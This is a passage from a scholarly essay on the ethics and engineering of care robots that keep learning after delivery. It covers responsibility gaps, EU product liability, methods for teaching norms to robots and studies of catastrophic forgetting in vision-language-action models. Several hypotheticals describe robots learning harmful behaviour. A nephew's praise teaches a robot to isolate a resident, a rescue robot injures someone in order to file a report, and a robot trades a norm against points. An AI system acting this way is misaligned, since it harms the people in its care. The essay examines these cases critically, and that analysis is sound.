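| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; a clear distribution of responsibilities |
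| Respect for autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimised bodies; influence for the subjects; freedom to withdraw |
| Justice | Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversal of harm or, if that is impossible, compensation |

Some of these conditions are hard for a robot fleet to meet. A maker that updates every home overnight is not scaling up gradually, although it could update fifty homes first. The woman can withdraw only if someone else is there to look after her, and the grandson can withdraw only by giving up his Sunday visits. If the local care service has dismissed its morning staff because the robots do their work, the town is locked in, and nobody can stop the experiment without leaving people alone in bed. Van de Poel would accept vulnerable people taking part if they had additional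 protection or stood to gain in particular, which is more permissive than the Kantian argument for excluding learning robots from some care roles.

A learning robot might never stop being experimental. A technology normally stops being experimental as people gain experience with it, but after five years with the care robot, some of that experience is with versions that no longer exist. Van de Poel makes a similar point about nuclear power. It has been in use for more than fifty years, but people have little experience with storing its waste compared with the 10,000 years for which the waste must be kept safe. If the robot keeps changing, the conditions would have to apply for as long as it is in use.

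Other philosophers question the word "experiment". The *Editors' Overview* of a collection on experiments and new technologies reports Peter Kroes's argument that scientific control loses its standard meaning once people and institutions are part of what is being studied. With the care robot, nobody can compare the woman's life to the same life with a robot that doesn't learn. In the same collection, Viola Schiaffonati describes a kind of control that people exercise only after a technology has entered society, having given up trying to foresee everything. That fits the care robot better, but people can learn less about causes from it. If the woman's health declines, nobody can repeat her fifth year without the robot to check whether it contributed.

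The comparison with experiments is still useful for understanding what people can learn about values. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, describes "moral learning" about how values work out in practice and how the balance between them may change. The woman's family may find after a year that they care more about her dignity in the mornings than about her taking every tablet exactly on schedule. They could hardly have told the maker this before the robot arrived.

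### The responsibility gap

Several of van de Poel's conditions assume that somebody is responsible for the experiment. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines do some harm for which nobody can be responsible.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for something only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
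2. A machine that learns in use acts on rules that it acquired after delivery. Its maker, programmer and user cannot predict these rules or fully check them.
3. So none of these people has enough control over what the machine does as a result.
4. Nobody else is a suitable candidate.
5. So some harms occur for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

The first premise describes how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The user learns from the manual what the machine will do, and so takes over control of it. She is responsible if she burns her house down with a candle, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. For the second premise, Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. He also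 imagines an advanced version of the robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child.

Matthias regards such mistakes as part of learning. A machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly, so its maker cannot remove every error without stopping it from adapting. The maker may be able to prove that the lift will keep average waiting times low in the long run, but that does not guarantee a short wait for any one journey.

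The step from the second premise to the third is the weakest. The maker of the robot dog could not have known that the dog would gallop that afternoon, but it knew that the dog would change its own gait in homes with children, and it could have limited the dog's speed. Matthias mentions in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. For a robot in a home, it seems to be the main one. A person who cannot control a particular act of the machine may still control whether it learns and within what limits.

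Van de Poel's meta-values also apply to this step. A maker that can monitor what the care robot learns and roll it back has a good deal of control over how long a bad habit lasts. If it doesn't use these powers, it is responsible for the neglect, even if it could not have foreseen the habit. Some of the gap remains, because harm may occur before anyone could have noticed a problem.

Matthias also claims that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones cannot explore planets or control traffic. That may be true of exploring planets, but reminding someone to take a tablet does not require a learning machine, since an alarm clock can do it.

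### Parents, pet owners and producers

Marino and Tamburrini reply that Matthias applies the first premise too broadly. They accept that a person without control may not be morally to blame, but point out that the law has long made people answer for harm without proof that they controlled it. Parents may have to answer for damage their children do if they failed to educate or supervise them properly. Owners answer for their pets, and factory owners for damage their workers cause. Producers answer for their goods on the principle *ubi commoda, ibi incommoda* (roughly, whoever takes the profit also takes the burdens).

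In such cases, courts and lawmakers have to decide which kinds of damage may occur, which of these are "socially sustainable", and how to distribute the compensation, rather than begin by looking for the person who controlled the chain of events. Marino and Tamburrini use "socially sustainable" to mean, roughly, damage that a society can accept as part of using the robots. They do not list which kinds qualify, but want scientists and engineers to assess the risks and benefits, and wider groups to ask for whose benefit the robots are used, whether access is fair and whether anyone's rights are at stake.

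Broken cups are an easy case for the care robot because they are cheap and the person who loses them can replace them. A missed heart tablet is a harder case because it may have no effect or may kill the person who needed it, and the household bears that risk while the company earns the profit. Frequency also matters, since a society might accept one serious injury a year across a million homes but not a thousand.

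The comparisons do not all place responsibility on the same person. A dog owner usually trains the dog herself and sees how it behaves. The woman in the flat also trains her robot, but several times a year it receives an update that she did not ask for and cannot inspect. It would be harsh to treat her like the owner of a badly trained dog, especially once her memory fails. The principle about profit would make the maker responsible instead. Parents are also an awkward model, because children grow up and become responsible for themselves. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later proposed criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines. A machine could then be the defendant in court, but people would still have to pay the damages.

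### Product liability for learned behaviour

EU law will soon place more of this burden on makers. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while rules from 1985 still govern older ones. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault. Software counts as a product. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale.

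A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Under the new directive, it loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. So the maker of the robot dog could not escape liability just by showing that the dog had learned to gallop on its own.

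The directive leaves some of Matthias's difficulty unresolved. A maker may still argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. Such a lack of knowledge is close to what van de Poel calls epistemic ignorance. No court has yet had to decide under the directive whether a habit that a robot learned from its resident counts as software within the maker's control.

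### Who answers at each stage of the robot's life

Liability law identifies someone to pay, but to prevent harm, people also need to know their duties beforehand. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a seminar of roboticists, philosophers and social scientists, defines accountability as the capacity to trace decisions, actions and changes back to specific actors. It divides a robot's life into five phases: design and manufacture, preparation for deployment, hardware and software updates, operation, and maintenance. The roadmap is an expert statement, does not cover the law, and raises more questions than it settles. Araiza-Illan and colleagues ask whether only the maker may update a robot or whether other firms and users may too, and they note that over-the-air updates can significantly change how a car drives. They want every hardware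 or software change to be accountable.

The five phases fit a learning robot only in part, because it changes during operation as well as through official updates. When the care robot drops the second reminder, no engineer has released an update, so nobody has signed a release note for the change. The handover in the seventh year is also easy to miss, because the robot is already in the flat and switched on. For the man, however, it is a new deployment, and somebody should prepare it for him. Unless a contract assigns this task, the landlord, the care service and the maker can each assume that one of the others will do it.

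Eiben and colleagues show why this is difficult, using a two-part test from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The system's behaviour must track human interests, and it must be traceable to at least one person who understands both how the process works and its moral significance. Eiben and colleagues conclude that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second part. In the flat, the maker's engineers who know how the robot learns have never met the woman, and her daughter, who knows what a missed tablet would mean, doesn't know how it learns. The maker could do much to solve this by naming one engineer whom the daughter can contact and who has the authority to roll the robot back.

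### Why compensation is not enough

A society can pay for harm without anyone answering for it. Matthias gives the example of a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the delay in radio signals. Nobody is at fault, and the public bears the cost. Insurance for care robots could work the same way, paying every injured resident without requiring anyone to explain or change anything.

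Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps that people tend to group together under the word "responsibility". There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody who can explain their own part in it, no public body that can give citizens an account of it, or nobody who sees it as their duty to prevent the next one. Compensation alone fills none of these gaps. The prospect of paying it may push a maker to take prevention more seriously, but it may not if the payments cost less than monitoring the robots.

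Liability law also leaves out much of what can make a robot unacceptable. The new directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not a breach of privacy alone. If the robot keeps video of the grandson after everyone has come to see that as an intrusion, he may have rights under data protection law, but he has not suffered any damage that the directive covers.

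Compensation for past harm also has little bearing on whether using the robot now is ethically acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues count redress as only one part of justifying a risk, and van de Poel lists compensation last among his sixteen conditions, for harm that nobody can reverse. If the woman died after missing her heart tablets, her daughter might receive a fair sum from the maker's insurer and still not know why the robot had stopped reminding her mother, or whether it would also stop reminding the next resident.

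## The view that the robot should keep learning moral norms

A person can correct the care robot only after noticing that something is wrong, and the woman's daughter did not notice until eleven pillbox compartments had gone unemptied. Supporters of the third view want the robot to learn what the people around it accept, so that fewer mistakes go uncorrected until someone notices them.

Supporters of this view argue that a home has too many norms for a maker to program in advance. A maker can program the robot not to crush a hand, but can't list when to knock or whom to tell about a fall, because the answers differ between households and change within them. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, propose that people learn norms flexibly, store them in an organised structure, activate the ones that fit the situation and keep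 updating them. They think robots that work closely with people need a similar capacity. Without it, a robot will sooner or later break a norm that matters to somebody, and neither the maker's next release nor a rollback will deal with most of these small offences.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made the general case for giving machines moral capacities in *Moral Machines* (2009). Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, summarises their distinction between operational and functional morality. If a machine has only operational morality, its designers and users have done all the moral thinking. A machine with functional morality can assess a moral problem and respond to it. A care robot that always gives two tablet reminders has operational morality, while one that weighed the woman's irritation against her heart condition would have some functional morality. Wallach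 and Allen do not claim that any existing machine is a full moral agent. Wallach wants machines to have moral capacities so that they don't cause harm as they become more autonomous.

Designers can program a moral theory into the machine (top-down) or let it learn from examples and rewards (bottom-up). Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, report that Wallach and Allen find a combination most promising. Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil (2018) emphasise the bottom-up approach. They propose that adaptive robots acquire social norms through social feedback, and they aim for behaviour that people find acceptable rather than an ethical ideal. In the simplest version, the robot acts, someone smiles or objects, and the robot becomes more or less likely to act that way in similar circumstances.

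Some philosophers go further and make learning a condition of ethical behaviour. Sharkey cites an argument by Miller and colleagues that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can reconsider them afterwards and reprogram itself to do better. By that standard, a robot that cannot change its behaviour after delivery could not make ethical decisions, even if it were safe.

### From what people want to what the robot seeks

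A robot that learns by itself may learn nothing its users care about. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) discusses robots that pick up skills without an assigned task by seeking novelty, surprise or greater competence. Alone in the flat, such a robot might spend the afternoon opening and closing a squeaky drawer, search a handbag or enter a forbidden room. Baldassarre and colleagues want to tie the robot's exploration to what people want from it. Their framework is theoretical, and they report no trial with a robot.

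A "purpose" is something that a designer or user wants. The framework represents it in a purpose space P, whose points describe possible situations in general terms. A utility function u gives each point a value, and the purpose consists of the points whose value is not zero:

$$P^U = \{p \in P : u(p) \neq 0\}.$$

A negative value marks a situation to avoid. The robot's internal counterpart of a purpose is a "desire", a technical term that implies no feelings. Designers hardwire some desires, which Baldassarre and colleagues call needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot learns others, called missions, from its users. An alignment function f links each point m in the robot's mission space M to a point in the person's purpose space, and m takes over that point's utility:

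$$M^U = \{m \in M : f(m) \in P^U\}, \qquad u_M(m) = u(f(m)).$$

Purposes and desires are general, so that they can apply in any home. Goals are the concrete observations that fulfil them in a particular place. The person and the robot sense the world differently, but their goals should correspond to the same physical states, which Baldassarre and colleagues call "triangular alignment". Suppose the woman wants company during the day.

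| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Her purpose | Company during the day |
| Her goal in this flat | Seeing the robot beside her armchair in the afternoon |
| The robot's desire (a mission) | Being near the resident between eight in the morning and ten at night |
| The robot's goal in this flat | A camera image of her face from a metre away, with the clock at 15:00 |
| The state of the world | The robot is beside her armchair at three o'clock |

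This can go wrong in several ways. She uses "day" to mean the hours when she is awake, but the robot may take it to mean daytime, so it visits during her three o'clock nap and records a success. Baldassarre and colleagues call this mismatch the purpose-desire alignment problem. Even with the right mission, the robot may mistake a coat on the armchair for her and stay with the coat. That is a failure of grounding, the step from a general desire to a concrete goal. If its battery is low at three, it also has to choose between keeping her company and recharging, which is a problem of arbitration between desires.

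The framework also distinguishes two standards of success. If $S^G$ is the set of states that fulfil the purpose, R(s) is the robot's competence at reaching state s, and c is the competence required, the user may want either

$$\exists\, s \in S^G : R(s) > c \qquad \text{or} \qquad \forall\, s \in S^G : R(s) > c.$$

For some purposes, the robot needs only one good way of fulfilling them, while for others it must master all the ways. To keep someone company, for example, it needs only one suitable place beside the armchair. A norm such as knocking before entering is more like the second case, because the robot has to follow it at every door.

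Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the teaching with sixteen imagined trials. The robot starts with a need for energy and a social need, which it satisfies by finding a smiling person. Its user then gives it the mission of visiting people by day, worth 1 point per visit. The robot still visits people at night because nothing penalises it for doing so, so the user adds a penalty of 10 points for night visits and a reward of up to 1 point for charging at night. In the last trial, the robot both visits a person and charges at night, and scores −9.

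In this example somebody has to notice the night visits and state the norm, much as on the second view, because the robot does not work out from the missing smile that a night visit is unwelcome. Adding up the points also lets the robot trade the norm against other gains. One night visit would be worth making if it somehow made eleven extra daytime visits possible. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative, a "hard hierarchy" in which the robot must fully satisfy its safety and ethical desires before other desires influence what it does. This comes close to an arrangement that defenders of fixed behaviour could accept, in which the robot learns only within tested limits.

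### Tuning a care robot's character

Virtue ethics judges people by their character and holds that they learn to act well by observing virtuous people. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, use this idea to adapt care robots to places with different ethical expectations. They reduce character to three settings: how strongly the robot favours a resident's autonomy, how strongly it favours their wellbeing, and how much risk it will take.

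In a simulation used to test the method, a robot reminds a resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose for a care worker to review later, or alert the care worker at once.

1. The robot checks each action against two rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.
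2. It calculates what each action would do for her autonomy and wellbeing. For autonomy, recording the incident scores 0.5 and reporting it scores −0.7. A repeated reminder scores −0.1 multiplied by the number of repeats.
3. It looks up the three most similar cases in a library of judgments by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care.
4. It may break a rule only if those judgments support doing so and the action fits its character.

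Ramanayake and Nallur ran six cases. The medicine was of low, medium or high importance (for example, a painkiller, blood pressure tablets or insulin), and the resident had previously missed either no doses or two. They gave the robot four characters. One favoured autonomy and avoided risk, one favoured autonomy and took risks, one favoured wellbeing and took risks, and one was moderate on autonomy, wellbeing and risk.

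All four robots alerted the care worker when the medicine was of high importance, or of medium importance with two doses already missed. Their characters made a difference only in the other three cases. When the resident refused a painkiller for the first time, the risk-taking robot that favoured autonomy eventually just recorded the missed dose, while the one that favoured wellbeing called the care worker. The cautious robot kept reminding her, because recording the missed dose carried more risk than its character allowed.

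Two ethicists rated the 24 results from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for the moderate robot, which kept asking the resident to take a medicine of low importance after she had missed two doses. The same ethicist was also dissatisfied when the two robots that favoured autonomy reported a refusal of medicine of medium importance after two missed doses, and expected robots of that character to override the expert's opinion.

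The ratings are weak evidence that the robots acted rightly. In that last case all four robots did the same thing, yet the second ethicist gave them 3, 3, 4 and 5. Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, so a robot could get a good rating partly by acting in character.

Ramanayake and Nallur also set the robots' characters by hand instead of having the robots learn them. Three settings cannot produce every pattern of behaviour a care home might want, and they do not intend this simplified version for real use. They recommend updating the library regularly as ethics evolves. Much of the learning would then take place in a list of cases that people can read. If the care robot stopped giving the second reminder, the daughter could see which judgments led to this. That would provide some of the transparency van de Poel wants from his meta-values.

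### Approval and moral rightness

People sometimes approve of things that are wrong. A care robot that learned only from the woman's smiles and scowls would drop the second reminder, which would please her but harm her health. Feedback also comes only from people who know what the robot is doing, so the grandson can't object to a recording that nobody has told him about.

A supporter can reply that approval is still evidence of what people accept, and that the robot should seek it from more people. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, by Malle, Rosen and colleagues, describes a process in which researchers identify a community's norms, build a robot that can learn them, and repeatedly use the community's feedback to check whether it complies. Because the feedback would come from a community, one household's odd preferences would count for less.

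But a whole community can be wrong too. People often discover this when someone argues that a familiar practice is unfair, and most others at first disagree. A robot that counted approval would side with the majority. Ramanayake and Nallur add that it may be wrong to impose a majority's values on a group with a distinct culture. Supporters of norm learning therefore need some limits that approval cannot change, such as the ethical desires at the top of Baldassarre and colleagues' hierarchy. People still have to choose those limits and revise them if they prove mistaken.

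### What a household can teach

Scheutz's *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning* considers machines that people teach through conversation, where even well-meaning teachers leave things out. Someone who tells a robot to build a fence will not think to add that it must not dismantle the neighbour's fence for materials. Scheutz also imagines a rescue robot that has learned to find and report wounded people, and that injures an unhurt person so that it can make a report. Human learners usually fill such gaps themselves, and a teacher may expect the same of a robot because it talks like a person.

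Some teachers are careless or malicious, and family members may want different things. Suppose the woman has a nephew who dislikes interruptions. He could praise the robot whenever it fails to pass on a call from her daughter. If nobody else was there to object, the robot would learn to isolate her, and all the feedback it received would be positive. Scheutz points out that connected robots could share what one has learned, so the nephew's lesson might reach other homes.

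It may also be hard to determine who or what is at fault when a lesson goes wrong. If the robot misses something important, the teacher may have explained it badly or the learning algorithm may have failed to pick it up. Scheutz worries that people will be blamed for such failures or blame themselves. A resident with a failing memory would struggle to defend herself.

Scheutz nevertheless sees an advantage in teaching with words. A person can explain a norm along with the task, whereas a robot that only watches people may never learn why they act as they do. The daughter could tell the robot that it must always pass on her calls, and why. Scheutz also wants robots to have mechanisms that prevent unethical behaviour whatever their teachers say. These would stop the nephew only if their designers had thought of isolation as a harm. He says there are no good answers yet about who may teach a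 robot and whose orders it should follow.

### Whether a care robot needs moral capacities

Sharkey doubts that either programming or training has brought robots close to moral competence. She found few trained systems, one of which learned from stories that members of the public had written about getting medicine from a pharmacy. It received a reward for each step that matched the usual course of events in the stories, and so learned to obtain the medicine legally instead of stealing it. The researchers had chosen the single scenario and designed the rewards.

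She also discusses an argument that human morality has a biological basis in care for one's family and in the capacity to feel pain and distress, which robots lack. She concludes that people should keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding, and she thinks good care for an older person requires it. Part of her 2017 evidence is out of date, because robots then could not reliably understand ordinary speech, while vision-language-action models now follow spoken instructions. But a robot that recognises the words "I'm fine" may still fail to notice that something is wrong with the woman who said them.

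Formosa and Ryan reply by distinguishing full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will, from "explicit ethical agents", which represent ethical considerations and act on them, perhaps in only one field. Explicit ethical agents do not need feelings. Formosa and Ryan also point out that machines have learned to play Go at expert level, although people cannot fully explain how to do it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a game of Go ends with a winner and there is no similar test of whether a reminder respected someone's dignity. Their answer to moral disagreement is stronger. People disagree about some ethical questions but broadly agree on many principles of healthcare, and that may be enough for a machine with one limited task.

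van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, question whether machines need moral reasoning in the first place. A therapy dog works among vulnerable people without having to reason about ethics. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. Makers fit guards to lawn mowers to prevent injuries. If a machine is too complex for anyone to predict, people can restrict where it works, as with a program that makes surprising moves but only in a game of Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that nobody should develop moral machines commercially until their supporters give better reasons for them.

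The care robot could follow Corti's example by telling the daughter about every missed dose and leaving the decision to her. This is simple and may often be the best arrangement, but the rule is itself a moral decision that the maker makes in advance for all residents. It treats a missed painkiller the same as missed insulin and gives the woman no say in what her daughter hears. Formosa and Ryan would ask which moral capacities suit which setting. For medication, it seems reasonable to give the robot a few limited capacities and have a person available to make difficult decisions. This does not show that the robot should learn moral norms in general.

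Van de Poel objects that moral reasoning adds complexity, which leads to unintended consequences. The simulation gives this some support, because a setting meant to limit risk led the cautious robot to remind the resident repeatedly. Ramanayake and Nallur call this less than ideal but predictable from the robot's character. Their design also limits the problem of complexity, because the robot chooses among a few actions and logs the cases behind each decision. If the care robot had instead learned its norms by changing its weights Θ in response to years of praise and complaints, a technician would find it much harder to trace unexpected, unwelcome behavior to its cause.

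### What would show norm learning working over years

Nobody appears to have tested norm learning in a robot over years of use. A good study would ask residents, visitors and carers each year how the robot should act in a range of everyday situations, including some that were not in its training. It would then compare a robot that learns norms with one whose norms stay fixed.

Suppose people describe 100 situations in the first year, and a fixed robot and a learning robot both handle all of them acceptably. By the fifth year, people have changed their minds about ten, so the fixed robot is right in 90. The learning robot has picked up all ten changes but now behaves unacceptably in 15 of the other situations, so it is right in 85. Researchers who counted only the changed norms would conclude that the learning robot did better.

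The study would also need situations in which people's approval does not match what is morally right. For example, a relative might praise the robot for ignoring the resident's requests to telephone a friend. People outside the household should judge whether the robot was right to learn from that praise. The handover to a new resident would also test the robot, which should stop acting on the woman's habits but still knock before entering the man's bedroom.

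Researchers would also have to record how the robot came to change its behaviour. If visitors began to object to stored video in the sixth year, for example, the robot might stop recording just those who complained, or it might recognise that other visitors would object too. If every change required a separate complaint, the robot would still depend mostly on people to keep it acceptable, and this view would offer little beyond the second view.

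## Whether robots lose skills and safety limits as they learn

The care robot may get worse at carrying soup as it learns to knock before entering the bedroom. Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability after training on something new, and engineers call it catastrophic when little of the ability remains. How often it happens matters to all three views. If new learning regularly destroys old skills, makers have a strong practical reason to finalize a robot's behavior before delivery, and a robot that keeps learning norms might lose the ones it already follows. The evidence comes from simulated robots and a few laboratory experiments with robot arms, and none of the robots worked in a home.

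### Why learning one task can damage another

A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training that improves one task may change weights that another depends on. For example, a network with only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, might have an error of $(w_1-1)^2$ at fetching a cup and $(w_1+w_2-4)^2$ at folding a towel.

The network first learns to fetch, ending with weights of 1 and 0, and then trains on folding alone. Training changes the weights in small steps, in the direction that reduces the current error fastest. Folding depends only on the sum of the weights, so both rise equally until they reach 2.5 and 1.5. This brings the folding error to zero but raises the fetching error from zero to 2.25. Weights of 1 and 3 would have made both errors zero, but training did not reach them because the folding error does not depend on keeping $w_1$ at 1.

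One remedy is experience replay, in which engineers keep some of the old data and mix it with the new. Training then has to reduce both errors, and in the example it settles on 1 and 3. Another is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for the old task. The best-known method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2,$$

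where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight i after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how important that weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fetching depends only on $w_1$, so the penalty holds $w_1$ at 1 and lets $w_2$ rise to 3. Once engineers have calculated the importance of each weight, they can delete the old recordings, which would suit a household that does not want them kept. But a real robot's network may have billions of weights, many of which matter a little to many tasks, and EWC scores each weight separately.

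### How to measure forgetting

Suppose a robot learns three tasks in turn, and engineers test it after each one on everything it has learned so far. The success rates here are invented.

| After training on | Fetching a cup | Opening the pillbox | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a cup | 90% | | |
| Opening the pillbox | 70% | 80% | |
| Folding a towel | 50% | 74% | 85% |

A common measure is negative backward transfer (NBT). Let $r_{k,j}$ be the success rate on task k after training on task j, and K the number of tasks. For every task except the last, the loss $f_k$ is the first score minus the average of the later ones:

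$$f_k = r_{k,k} - \frac{r_{k,k+1}+\dots+r_{k,K}}{K-k}, \qquad \text{NBT} = \frac{f_1+\dots+f_{K-1}}{K}.$$

Fetching began at 90% and later averaged 60%, a loss of 30 points. Opening the pillbox lost 6 points. The last task has no later scores, so its loss counts as zero. NBT is therefore (30 + 6 + 0)/3, or 12 points. A negative value would mean that later training had improved performance on the old tasks.

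Other researchers use backward transfer (BWT), which compares each old task's final score with its first score and leaves out the last task. In this example, BWT is (−40 − 6)/2, or −23. The same robot has a forgetting score of 12 or −23 depending on the formula, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

Both measures can also give a bad robot a good score. A robot that succeeded 10% of the time on every task, before and after each update, would have forgotten nothing, so researchers also report how well the robot does its tasks.

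### Pretrained robots and replay

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested two large vision-language-action models, Pi0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, that had already learned from large collections of images, text and robot recordings. The models then learned simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robots that learn one task after another. Its four suites each contain ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove or a bottle of ketchup in a basket. For comparison, the researchers trained three smaller models from scratch.

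When the robots replayed 20% of the old data, average forgetting (NBT, where 0.01 is one percentage point) was −0.016 for the large model Pi0, 0.027 for the large model GR00T, and between 0.127 and 0.245 for the small models. With 2% of the old data, the large models forgot more (about 0.1 to 0.2) but still much less than the small ones (0.4 to 0.5). With 0.2%, all of them forgot almost everything.

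The large models forgot badly without replay, so the word "resistant" needs qualification. These NBT figures are for LIBERO-Object, one of the suites. With ten tasks, the highest possible value is 0.9.

| Training method | Pi0 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | 0.696 | 0.752 |
| New task with EWC | 0.608 | 0.766 |
| New task with replay | −0.007 | 0.004 |

The weight penalty that worked perfectly in the two-weight example made almost no difference here. *RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with another kind of model on three LIBERO suites. Forgetting was 83 to 99 points out of 100 with or without EWC, but replaying ten stored demonstrations per old task reduced it to between 2 and 5.

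Pretraining helped prevent forgetting mainly when there was little old data to replay. With 20% replay, a version of Pi0 trained from scratch also forgot almost nothing, but it succeeded in only 66% of its attempts, compared with 86% for the fully pretrained version, so it had less skill to lose.

Liu and colleagues also retrained Pi0 on tasks that it appeared to have forgotten. It regained its best earlier performance in 6 to 11% of the original training steps, whereas a small model needed more steps than it had the first time on three of the four suites. Much of Pi0's knowledge had evidently survived, although the robot was no longer using it. A technician could therefore restore a lost skill quickly, but only after somebody had noticed the loss, and only if the original recordings still existed, since the retraining used all of them.

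### Ten tasks on real robot arms

Simulated results may overstate how well robots retain skills as they learn. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, give three reasons. The tasks in benchmarks like LIBERO resemble one another. Pretraining may have included the benchmark data, in which case models that seem to retain new skills are recalling old ones. Earlier experimenters also used information about later tasks to prepare the data for the first task.

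The last problem is the scale of the robot's movements. A network usually outputs numbers within a standard range, and software converts them into movements using statistics from the training data. An output of 0.5 might mean moving 5 cm on one task's scale and 15 cm on another's. If engineers calculate one scale from all ten tasks in advance, it will suit them all. The care robot's maker can't do that in the first year because it doesn't know what the robot will learn in the sixth.

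Zhu and colleagues therefore used two real arms, four cameras and π0.5, a later model in the Pi0 family. Five tasks needed one arm (such as hanging up a cup) and five needed both (such as folding a T-shirt). People recorded 300 to 500 demonstrations of each task by remote control. The robot could score up to 100, with partial credit for completing some of the steps. It first learned each group of five tasks separately.

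| Training method | One-arm tasks: average score at the end | BWT | Two-arm tasks: average score at the end | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, new data only | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| All five tasks at once | 82.6 | | 83.2 | |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

The robot's score for hanging up a cup fell to zero without replay. When it used replay, it did better than a robot trained on all five tasks at once for the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that tasks interfere with one another when a robot learns them simultaneously.

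Success depended on the settings. On the one-arm tasks, BWT was +1.5 when a fifth of the training batches came from old data, −8.75 when a tenth did, and −21.1 when a twentieth did. When half did, old skills improved further, but the robot learned new tasks less well. The amount of old data stored mattered less, since keeping 2% was enough to prevent forgetting. The movement scale also needed to be consistent. Keeping the first task's scale throughout worked best, but this works only if that task includes a wide enough range of movements.

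Even these settings failed when Zhu and colleagues put all ten tasks into one sequence that alternated between one arm and two. While the robot trained on one-arm tasks, it forgot what to do with the idle arm. Raising the share of replay to 30% and drawing two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm ones brought average BWT to −2.7. Zhu and colleagues found this remedy after seeing the robot fail, but a maker would have to find it before sending the update to people's homes, so testing after each update is important.

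The method also needs to store more demonstrations if the number of tasks keeps growing. Zhu and colleagues kept the total constant, at 20% of the demonstrations for a typical task. If a typical task has 500 demonstrations, the robot stores 100 in total, or 20 per task after five tasks. After 100 tasks, it would have one demonstration of each, and nobody has tested whether that is enough.

### Old tasks in unfamiliar conditions

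A robot may retain a skill only under the conditions in which it practised. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, repeated the LIBERO experiment with Pi0 and replay, and also found almost no forgetting. They then tested the same tasks under seven kinds of change: background, lighting, camera position, object layout, the robot's starting position, instruction wording and sensor noise. In the table, "changed" is the average over all seven.

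| LIBERO suite | Success just after learning, familiar conditions | Success just after learning, changed conditions | NBT, familiar conditions | NBT, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79% | 52% | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | 91% | 64% | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 72% | 47% | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 56% | 18% | −0.036 | 0.16 |

The robot was worse in changed conditions from the start, which is common. But it then lost most of the ability it did have, often after learning only one or two more tasks. (The figure of 0.16 for LIBERO-10 is low mainly because the robot had little to lose.)

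The likely explanation resembles the one for the two-weight network. The replayed data came only from familiar conditions, so training did not penalize losing whatever let the robot cope with others. Ruiz and colleagues also found that, in changed conditions, signals inside the network still contained information about the object's location, but in a form that a simple readout trained in familiar conditions could not use. They caution that this evidence is correlational. They also tested only one model with one replay setting and one random seed, and a few of their averages include cases with as few as four test scenes.

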